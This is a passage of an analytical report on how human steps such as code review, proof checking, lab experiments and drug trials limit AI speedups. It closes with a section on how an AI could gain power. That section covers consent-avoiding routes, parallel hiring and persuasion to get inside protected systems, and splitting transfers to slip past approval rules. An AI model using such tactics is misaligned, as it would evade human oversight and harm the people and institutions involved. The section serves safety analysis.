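Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically. Overall delays then fell, but mainly because fewer changes went through the slower human review. Among changes that a person had commented on, the slowest tenth used to take at least 63 hours from first commit to merging. That figure peaked at about 114 hours in the study period and was still about 73 hours in 2026.

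The company doubled its throughput, but carefully reviewed changes did not arrive any sooner. AI-written changes took about 22 percent longer than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. Timing starts at the first commit, so it excludes any time AI saved before then.

### Who does the reviewing?

The two company studies' findings seem to conflict on how much reviewing AI does. According to Woodruff, 79 percent of the firms in Chen and Stratton's data have adopted AI review tools, yet people still do most of the reviewing. In the other study, AI reviewed more changes than people did.

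Much of this difference comes from counting different things. The second study counts the share of changes that got at least one review of each kind. An automatic reviewer can review nearly every change once, while two colleagues review a difficult one several times. People did most of the reviewing in that study too if individual reviews are counted instead. Automated accounts produced about 38 percent of the review records over the whole period, though review bots wrote about half of the comments.

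The rest of the difference is probably real. Chen and Stratton estimate an average over hundreds of firms, many of which had used agents for only a short time. The study by He and colleagues describes one unusually enthusiastic firm as of April 2026, where a public target rewarded merging rather than careful reading. The two studies also have opposite findings on how thorough review is. The typical firm wrote more comments per change, while at this firm the share of changes with a human comment nearly halved.

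In open-source projects for AI research, human review seems to continue under ordinary use of AI but to become much less common when the volume of submissions gets very large. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that someone other than the submitter reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically eight points lower, but that gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. For accounts that use automation to submit pull requests in bulk, the rate fell below 30 percent.

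So far, AI reviewers don't appear to make code review easier. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a November survey of 2,590 developers, 82 percent of whom had used AI to review code. Those who used it more did not find reviewing less difficult. This is weak evidence against the tools, because developers with the most to review have the most reason to use them.

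### How well the studies agree

| | Demirer and colleagues | Chen and Stratton | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Public projects on GitHub | 655 firms | One firm |
| People | More than 100,000 | About 720,000 | 802 |
| Pull requests | +65% (interactive agents) | +36% (agents) | +46% from AI, doubled in all |
| Finished work | +20% releases | +14% issues | not measured |
| Sign of trouble with quality | More apps with hardly any users | None in bug reports | None in reversed changes |

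In both studies that measured finished work, the increase was 30 to 40 percent as large as the increase in pull requests. The results are surprisingly close given how different hobby projects are from company software. Vendors' figures follow the same pattern. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Faros AI data on more than 10,000 developers, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests and finished 21 percent more tasks, while review took 91 percent longer. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* describes 28 million runs of CircleCI, a service that tests and builds software, in which activity rose sharply on experimental copies of the code but was flat or falling on the main version.

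Only Chen and Stratton's study ties the gap directly to human reviewers, because it measures the wait for review. The model in the GitHub study only assumes that human effort is the scarce resource. Some of the missing releases may instead be stuck in automatic testing, or developers may not have wanted to publish more often.

None of the three studies could assign AI at random. People who choose to adopt a tool may expect to gain from it, and firms that pay Jellyfish to monitor their engineers are probably better organised than most. The GitHub study covers only public work. Private company data on one autonomous agent suggest that the study's method finds about a quarter of the agent's users and captures 73 percent of those users' activity with it. The gain at the firm with the target is closer to a best case than an average, because of the firm's unlimited budgets and eager management.

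The measures of quality are the weakest part of all three. At that firm, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier one stayed flat. But the share can stay flat even if mistakes and pull requests both double, and some faults take years to surface. He and colleagues rule out only a sudden collapse in quality. If faults are accumulating unnoticed, engineers will later have to fix some of the work now counted as output.

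### A lasting limit or a lag?

Several findings suggest that finished software is catching up. An early version of Chen and Stratton's study, reported by Jellyfish, covered 500 companies and found no significant rise in features shipped. The August version ruled out a rise of more than 12 percent in finished issues, but the November estimate is just above 12 percent. Some of the change may come from the different set of firms, but some is probably due to longer use of AI and better models.

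Gains also grew over time in the other two studies. At the company with the target, the effect of adopting AI grew from a factor of about 1.5 after three months to 2 after nine. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, commits jumped after Anthropic released the model Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The first increase looks like users learning and the second like better AI, but the data can't fully separate the two causes. Jellyfish also reports that many companies still use AI for old bugs and maintenance rather than important work. This caution could fade within a year or two.

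Other obstacles seem likely to take longer to remove. The company's gain was 44 percent in code projects started since 2022 but only 12 percent, not clearly different from zero, in older ones. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI tools can resolve bottlenecks as long as the process doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Review depends heavily on such knowledge, which is why familiar reviewers do most of it. A model that could read a company's whole history of code and decisions might acquire much of that knowledge, but nobody in these studies had such a model that they trusted to review code alone.

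Anthropic also has bottlenecks besides review. In a June 2026 talk, Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code, named verification and security, according to O'Reilly.

Companies can remove much of the review queue whenever they choose, as the firm with the target did, so the queue is a limit only while they value what reviewers catch. A firm could measure that value by randomly choosing which low-risk changes skip human review. Users' attention would still be a limit, because faster review would put more apps into stores where developers already struggle to find ten users for their existing ones.

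## Case reports from mathematics, biology and medicine

Averages over thousands of developers don't show how the steps of a single project fit together. A few prominent cases from 2026 are dated in enough detail to show what happened after AI finished its part. In mathematics, a computer could do the checking that used to delay results for months. In biology, a laboratory had to test the results, and in medicine, testing a new drug has to wait for a slow disease to run its course.

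### Navier–Stokes in 105 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents found out:

1. On 1 September, OpenAI started groups of agents on every open Millennium Prize problem, a list of famous questions that carry $1 million each. Some groups tried to prove that a fluid can blow up and others that it can't.
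2. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours.
3. Staff moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to pass the best ideas from one group to another.
4. About 88 hours after the launch, a group of some 10,000 agents had a proof. In it, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest, and the fluid blows up.
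5. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, translated the proof into the computer language Lean and verified it, which took 17 more hours.

The whole job took 105 hours. It cost "millions of dollars", according to executives quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). People still chose the problems and decided where to send the agents, but they made those decisions within the 88 hours.

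Human referees can take months to find an error in a proof. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and several mathematicians checked it for two months before one of them asked a question that exposed a gap. Wiles then needed a year to repair it.

If referees had needed six months to check the Navier–Stokes proof, the whole job would have taken about 4,470 hours, with 98 percent of that time spent on refereeing. Finding the proof instantly would have made the job only 1.02 times faster, while replacing the referees with a 17-hour machine check would have made it 43 times faster.

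### How a proof checker replaces a referee

Mathematicians writing proofs for people skip steps that an expert can fill in. The referee has to fill them in and decide whether each one follows. In Lean, the author has to write out every definition and step in a formal language. A program called the kernel then checks whether each step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or from something already proved. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or on understanding why it works.

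Until recently, writing out every step of a proof took people so long that few did it. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to put its proof into Lean, which mathematicians expected to take years. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days, according to Anthropic. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including proofs of 29,500 intermediate theorems. If the community project would have taken five years, the agents were about 166 times faster.

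People did very little during those 11 days. A small team started the run, and Anthropic reports that humans wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents which part to finish soon.

The 11 days don't include some earlier human work, though. In the first attempts the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating well. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of which theorems depend on which others. Four people built the platform, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory. Other projects can reuse it, so that work doesn't have to be repeated. Anthropic researchers with three ordinary subscriptions later used it to formalise another well-known theorem, about sums of three primes, in three days.

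The checker itself can have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean display a bogus proof as correct. Lean's developers have since fixed it. Such a bug is serious, but it doesn't make human referees necessary again, because a computer can recheck old proofs with the repaired version.

### Is it the right theorem?

A proof checker establishes that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is the one people wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, gives the example of stating Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean for all "natural numbers". In Lean these include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, but nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because there may then be a valid proof of the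 wrong theorem.

The Lean code released with a mathematics paper is sometimes not meant to cover the main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

How long the human check takes depends on the definitions. The check took almost no time for Fermat's Last Theorem, because Lean's main library already contained a trusted statement and a program confirmed that Claude's version matched it. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean, is much harder to check. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. An expert who read 200 lines an hour would need 28 hours to read all the definitions.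 Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

In these cases, the amount of human checking depends on the length of the statement, not the proof, which counts against Liang's assumption that more output always takes more checking. But this objection holds only if people want just the final theorem. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes connecting two large Lean libraries to prove a famous conjecture about symmetry. People who build on such a library also rely on its intermediate definitions, and someone has to judge whether these still mean the right thing after each update. Guu warns that the burden of this review will tempt people to skip it and accumulate what he calls "semantic debt".

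The best-documented human check concerns quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts reviewed the proof before its release. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that a computer had already settled whether the proof was valid, and that the committee had to find out whether the theorem it proved was the one OpenAI had announced.

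Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the definitions with the standard ones on 3 November and had finished by 25 November. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee devised stronger tests, which the proof passed. The review took up to 30 days. If the proof had taken 105 hours, like the one for Navier–Stokes, a 30-day review would account for 87 percent of the total time.

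The committee then stopped holding material back until physicists agree on a policy. It released everything else it had from OpenAI, including items it marked as unassessed. Other people can now study a proof while the committee reviews it, so the review no longer delays them. But they may build on a theorem that turns out to be the wrong one.

### Credit and understanding

Lean also doesn't check who deserves credit. The Yang–Mills committee found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof relies on. The Navier–Stokes proof led to a more bitter dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent about a year using language models to help them develop two other mathematicians' method. On 15 August they used it to prove blowup for fluids without viscosity, Scientific American reports. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents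 saw this work. It concedes that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products could have helped improve its models, but thinks this unlikely.

Disputes over credit can slow research even though they don't make a theorem less certain. The Yang–Mills committee held the proof back partly to examine attribution, and mathematicians who fear losing credit may keep their best ideas away from AI.

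Understanding takes longer still. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, on the blog of Terence Tao, one of the winners (Tao, 2026). It accepts that AI can solve major problems but calls this only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Mathematicians used to absorb a new method through years of talks, discussions and simplifications, until it was ready for a textbook. The medallists think these processes "invariably take time" because they depend on people talking to each other.

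Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians' idea of understanding has always changed. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups was already too long for one person to fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI's proofs afterwards, as they do with human proofs.

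Nguyen's "afterwards" matters for the speed of research because, although students have to do their own learning, the next discovery doesn't always have to wait for it. OpenAI's agents built on their solution for fluids without viscosity within days, before anyone outside the company could have studied it. The speedup therefore depends on what counts as the finished result. Someone who only needs to know whether fluids can blow up had an answer in 105 hours, but a lecturer who wants students to understand why may wait years. Finding the proof faster would hardly shorten that wait.

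### Biology: the wait moves to the laboratory

Theoretical physics lies between mathematics and the laboratory sciences. In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, Kagan-Kans (2026) describes a physicist whose doctoral calculations had taken a year and 500 handwritten pages. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced the core of them in 10 hours. In a test with 50 unpublished problems, each about a day's work for a leading physicist, GPT-6 Astra seemed to get nearly 90 percent right, but it then pointed out errors in the physicists' own answers, and its true score was 49 out of 50. A check against the physicists' answers alone would have rejected about five correct results. Even when a calculation is perfect, physicists still need an experiment to establish that nature behaves as the theory predicts.

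Biology relies on experiments much more heavily than mathematics does. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence against viruses that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. CNN reported that, as of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

A DNA sequence can suggest that a bacterium makes a certain enzyme, and similar enzymes may offer clues to what it does. To confirm this, biologists have to produce the enzyme, test it on various molecules, and see what happens to bacteria that lack it. Those steps need skilled people and time for cells to grow. Researchers first noticed the strange repeated sequences of the original CRISPR in 1987, but it was 2007 before an experiment showed that they protect bacteria from viruses. Better tools and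 far more interest should make the wait much shorter this time. Still, even if finding out what the enzymes do takes only three months, the 21 hours of searching will be about 1 percent of the total time.

The 21 hours may also leave out human work. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research in Copenhagen, told CNN that the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, though he did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

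In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models can design new proteins that attach to a chosen target, which is how many drugs work. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found signs of binding for all five targets, but only about 11 percent of the designs worked, according to a summary of a report in Nature.

Nobody could tell beforehand which designs, about one in nine, would bind, so the tests were essential. But a low success rate needn't add much delay. If each design independently had an 11 percent chance of binding, a laboratory would need to test 26 for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. It can make and test all 26 in parallel in about the time one takes, typically a few weeks. More accurate designs would save materials and staff time but wouldn't produce the first result much sooner. Binding is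 only an early step towards a drug, and later tests in animals and people are harder to run in bulk. This fits the scientists' survey, in which more people reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses than a shrinking one.

### Medicine: rentosertib

Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. On 9 September 2026, the company gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the last large test before approval. Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug discovered with generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

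AI helped Insilico most at the start of drug development. The company has said it needed about 18 months to get from a biological target to a drug candidate, which it announced in early 2021. Preparation and smaller trials took another 5.6 years. If approval takes 3.5 more years, the total will be 10.6 years. If the first step would have taken four years without AI, the total would have been 13.1 years, and AI will have made the whole process about 1.24 times faster. Designing the drug instantly would have raised that only to 1.44 times.

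The table gives a plausible division of the next 3.5 years, not Insilico's own schedule. It assumes that doctors follow each patient for a year, as is usual in trials for this disease, and that the drug goes through an American review, which normally takes about 12 months, or eight with priority status. The last column assumes that AI halves recruitment time and does most of the paperwork.

| Step | Months | Months with AI and priority review |
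|---|---|---|
| Recruiting patients | 14 | 7 |
| Following the last patient for a year | 12 | 12 |
| Analysing the data and writing the application | 4 | 1 |
| Regulatory review | 12 | 8 |
| Total | 42 | 28 |

That is a speedup of 1.5. AI could speed up recruitment by searching hospital records for suitable patients, but each patient still has to understand the risks and agree to take part. Adding more hospitals would also speed up recruitment. During the review, AI could check the statistics and find gaps in the application, but only the regulator can decide to rely on AI's work or to grant priority. Cowen's argument about drug approval focused on the regulator, but in this schedule recruitment and waiting on the disease take more than twice as long as the review.

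The course of the disease limits the speedup to a factor of 3.5, even if everything else takes no time. If a regulator accepted six months of follow-up instead of twelve, the difference between the drug and a placebo would be roughly half as large, because lungs scar slowly. Researchers need about four times as many patients to detect a difference half as large, and recruiting the extra patients could easily take longer than the six months saved.

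A better early sign of success would avoid this problem. If AI could predict a year's decline from scans taken after three months, and the regulator trusted the prediction, the 28 months would fall to 19. But researchers would first have to compare these predictions with real patients' decline over a full year. They have already done at least some of that waiting in earlier trials, and the data from those trials may be enough for the comparison.

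### What the cases share

In biology and medicine, AI shortened its own part of the work so much that other steps now take most of the time. The Navier–Stokes and Fermat proofs are different because software did the checking as well as the search or the writing. How much the steps after AI's part can shrink depends largely on where the missing information is. A computer can check a proof because everything needed to confirm it is in the proof. The Yang–Mills committee needed weeks because what mathematicians meant by a theorem is partly in their heads. The function of a new enzyme isn't in any DNA database, and no data on the effect of taking rentosertib for a year exists until the year has passed. A better model can help people choose experiments or need fewer of them, but it can't look up a result that nobody has observed.

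These cases are a poor guide to how often AI produces such speedups, because companies announce successes. In September, OpenAI's agents worked on all the open Millennium Prize problems and several others, and the company reported solutions to two. Only 43 percent of the text the agents generated went into Navier–Stokes. The companies also timed their own work and chose when to start counting. The 11-day Fermat run, for example, came after failed attempts. Rentosertib is in the news because it has got further than other drugs of its kind, so its progress isn't evidence of how many others failed earlier.

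It is harder to tell whether fame distorts the human part of these cases. Five eminent experts looked at the Yang–Mills proof within days, whereas an ordinary paper may wait months for a referee. But they were also much more careful than most referees would be, and an ordinary theorem usually needs fewer unfamiliar definitions. OpenAI's 722 papers are a less selective sample, although the company chose which results to publish. For each theorem with Lean code, mathematicians could record when someone first confirmed that the formal statement matched the paper and how many hours that took.

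## What a human bottleneck would mean for an AI gaining power

Slow trials and regulators make patients wait years for treatments. The same slowness could protect people if an AI system, or a small group using one, tried to gain wealth, political office or control over others. Those efforts also include steps that require humans. Owners have to agree to sell, directors have to sign, voters have to vote, workers have to take the job, and soldiers and officials have to obey. If these steps don't speed up, Amdahl's law limits how quickly anyone can gain power, however fast the AI is.

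### The case for a human pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They expect capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but think people can stop capability from turning into dangerous power. Organisations don't give a system authority over important decisions until it has worked reliably on less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

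Proving reliability takes time. AlphaZero learned to beat everyone at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Driverless cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but the process took more than two decades because each round put people at risk and could be only somewhat bigger than the last. In a follow-up in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

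This is a good argument about power that other people hand over. How far it extends depends on whether every route to power contains a human step, whether rivals face the same step, whether an AI can hire or persuade many people at once, and whether doing harm requires the step at all.

### Routes that avoid consent

Someone who wants power can choose between routes, and AI can change which one is fastest. Suppose one route takes 100 days without AI, including 50 days of work that only humans can do, and another takes 200 days, including 10 days of such work. If AI does the rest 100 times faster, the first route takes 50.5 days and the second takes 11.9. Anyone who estimated the delay from the first route, because it is faster without AI, would expect more than four times as much warning as they got.

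| Aim | Usual human step | Route that avoids or shrinks it |
|---|---|---|
| Political office | Votes, on a fixed date | Advising someone who already holds office |
| Wealth | Owners who agree to sell, regulators who approve | Trading in markets where software already deals with software |
| Control by force | Soldiers and officials who obey | Autonomous weapons and AI officials |
| Control of computers | The owner's permission | Breaking in |

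The situation in the first row can arise without an AI seizing power. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, points to reports that American officials may have used a chatbot to work out the tariffs of April 2025. The government denies it. Whether or not that happened, when a politician signs what an AI recommends, the human step remains but most of the delay is gone.

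The third row matters most, because taking power by force has always needed many people's cooperation. In August 1991, a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could replace the people plotters have needed. They worry about AI workforces loyal only to a leader, secret loyalties built into AI systems, and a few people having sole access to the most capable AI. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), applies the same reasoning to governments already in power. Autocrats today are limited by how inhumane the people who carry out their orders are willing to be, and capable enough AI would remove that limit.

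But plotters would first need the weapons and the AI officials to be in place, which takes factories, budgets and commanders willing to hand over control. These steps still need people, but they come years before the coup, when those people may not realise what they are making possible. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thinks a misaligned AI, one that doesn't share its user's aims, could more easily take the power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust it and couldn't easily use people to control it.

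Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because so much of it is classified and it needs separate treatment. That is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but it omits the route to power that depends least on human consent. Computer break-ins can also bypass human consent. In 2026, AI agents entered outside computer systems without any person approving that step.

### When rivals have fewer human steps

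If every competitor needs the same signatures, faster AI gives none of them much of a lead, but there is a danger when some need fewer signatures than others. Suppose two groups use equally fast AI on plans that would each take ten years without it. Human steps make up 10 percent of the first group's plan and 2 percent of the second's.

| AI's speed on the rest | Speedup at h = 10% | Speedup at h = 2% | Second group's lead |
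|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 1.6 times |
| 100 | 9.2 | 34 | 3.7 times |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 48 | 4.8 times |
| no limit | 10 | 50 | 5 times |

With AI 100 times faster than people, the first group needs 13 months and the second less than four, so the second could carry out two more plans of the same size before the first finishes. Human steps limit how fast either group can go, but the second still has a large lead. Having fewer human steps can even make up for much slower AI. With a human share of 2 percent, the second group could match the first using AI only 11 times faster than people.

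A temporary lead might become permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a country or company at the frontier could use its lead to file patents on an unprecedented scale or to shape regulation in its favour. Slow human examination of patents gives rivals little protection. Examiners may take years over an application, but in most countries the right to a patent goes to whoever filed first, so a company could file applications across a whole field before any of them were examined.

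Other people can sometimes take a lead away, though. The driverless-car company Cruise expanded more aggressively than its competitor Waymo and had a worse safety record. Narayanan and Kapoor say that losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind. The regulator could stop Cruise because the company needed permission to use the roads. The AI Futures Project expects the most aggressive users to set the pace, and thinks the ones that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. A regulator would find it much harder to stop an army than a driverless-car company.

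### Hiring and persuading many people at once

The formula treats human steps as serial, but many steps in gaining power can run in parallel. An AI with money could hire a thousand contractors in an afternoon, give each one a day's work and never tell any of them what the whole project is for. Together they would do a thousand days of human labour in one day. A large company would organise the work in much the same way, but the AI would not need any manager to understand the plan.

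Persuasion can grow the same way. A canvasser who talks to 40 voters a day would need 25,000 working days to reach a million. Instances of an AI model could hold a million conversations in one evening, if people were willing to talk. Rival campaigns could do the same, and voters would probably stop answering.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that subjects in tests of AI persuasion have stood to lose very little, such as a £20 bonus they could give to charity. The AI Futures Project replies that there is no reason for persuasion to stop at the level of the most persuasive people so far, since someone who had only ever seen their own village could not have predicted Steve Jobs. Neither side offers a test with serious stakes, so the disagreement is unresolved. The prediction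 also doesn't account for how many people an AI can talk to, or cover wages and bribes, which appeal to people's interests.

Asking many people helps an AI most when it needs only one of them to agree. Suppose 300 employees could each let an AI into a protected system, and each has a 1 percent chance of agreeing if asked, independently of the others. If the AI asks all of them, the chance that at least one agrees is about 95 percent. But if each employee also has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting the request, the chance of at least one report is about 95 percent too.

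None of this works when only one particular person can complete a step. An AI that needs a certain judge's ruling can't get it sooner by writing to 300 other judges.

### Doing harm may not need the slow steps

Jones warns that the weak links that slow AI's benefits may also make its risks arrive sooner. Machines must take over nearly all the tasks in a chain to produce large gains, but damage to one link can stop the whole chain. His example is someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

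The weak-link formula shows how lopsided this can be. Take a task that accounts for 10 percent of costs, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3 and no chance for workers to move. If its output changes by a factor x and everything else stays the same, total output changes by a factor of

(0.9 + 0.1·x^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ ≈ −2.33 at this σ

| Output of the one task | Total output |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much | +4.6% |
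| Twice as much | +3.6% |
| Half as much | −14% |
| A tenth as much | −74% |

An unlimited supply of that task's output would raise the economy's total output by only 4.6 percent, while losing nine-tenths of the task's output would destroy most of the total. Real economies can reduce the loss by using stocks and spare capacity and by moving workers between jobs, so the last row describes the first weeks after an attack better than the following years. An attacker also has to get past whatever guards the link, but none of these defences depends on how slowly companies adopt AI.

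In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) distinguish between AI's effects on jobs and its misuse. They argue that AI will affect jobs slowly because organisations take a long time to adopt it, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for that. In their view, the risk from misuse depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how much society invests in resilience.

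Human steps can tip that balance against the defenders. Suppose attackers need 20 days to turn a newly published software flaw into a break-in, and a hospital needs ten days to install the repair, including three for people to test and approve it. The hospital finishes ten days before the attackers. If AI does everything except the testing and approval 100 times faster, the attackers need about five hours and the hospital needs just over three days. Patients' records are then exposed for almost three days, even though the hospital installs the repair more than three times as fast as before. The hospital could regain its lead by approving certain kinds of repair in advance, or by using AI to find flaws before the attackers do. Google has already added language models to its tools for testing open-source software.

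Biological attacks are harder to defend against. Amodei points out that a dangerous virus spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require many people to organise very quickly. An attacker may also face a human bottleneck at the start, since making a weapon can take months of patient work. Amodei accepts that most disturbed individuals may not have that patience, but he doesn't want to rely on this because a determined group needs to succeed only once.

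### Human approval as a safeguard

Deliberately adding steps that require a person's approval can give people more time to respond and give someone a chance to refuse. But if an official approves every request within a week, the step adds at most a week's delay without improving safety.

Requiring a person to approve every action also doesn't scale. Suppose an AI takes 10,000 actions a day and a reviewer can properly judge 100. Either the AI slows to 1 percent of its speed, or the reviewer approves the other 99 percent without properly judging them. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to stay in control, but they expect approval of every action to become a rubber stamp or lose out to less safe competitors. They prefer audits, software that monitors the AI and alerts a person when something looks wrong, strict limits on what each system can access, and automatic shutdowns.

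Human approval works better for the few actions that nobody can undo, such as firing a weapon, moving a very large sum or switching off the monitoring. If these make up one in 1,000 of 10,000 daily actions, the reviewer has ten a day and time to think about each. The software that picks out those ten becomes the weak point. An AI could avoid review by splitting one large transfer into 50 small ones, so the rules also need to limit totals.

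People disagree about how long such controls would hold. The AI Futures Project agrees that they are useful, but mainly while AI is close to human level. It says that relying on them against a far more capable AI would be like relying on a secure web connection for protection from a national intelligence agency. It would rather make sure that the AI's goals don't lead it to attack. For the next few years these approaches don't conflict, since controls can give researchers more time to work on AI's goals.

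### A slower rise can go just as far

Amdahl's law limits how soon a project finishes, but not how large it is. A group that owns 0.01 percent of the world's wealth will own half of it in about 40 years if the group's wealth grows 30 percent a year and everyone else's grows 3 percent. If steps that require humans hold the group's growth to 10 percent, it will take about 140 years. In either case, something else has to stop the group, such as a tax, a competition authority or a rebellion.

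Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim about the human pace to a world with far more advanced AI than today's, and say they don't know what comes after it. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote with the AI 2027 team and published in Asterisk in November 2025, says that if developers build and deploy "strong AGI" within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful.

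A slower rise gives other people more time to respond. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026), summarising a talk by Jones and Tonetti, suggests that a 75-year delay before growth explodes may leave humanity time to deal with inequality and AI's existential risks. That is too hopeful if Jones is right about weak links, because the delay applies to the explosion in growth, and a serious attack could come decades earlier. In his slides, Jones warns that changes can be enormous even if they take 30 years instead of five, and he wants people to use the intervening years to prepare. He thinks it would be easy to justify spending a third of 1 percent of American GDP, about $100 billion, on AI safety, and raises the idea of taxing AI chips to pay for it.
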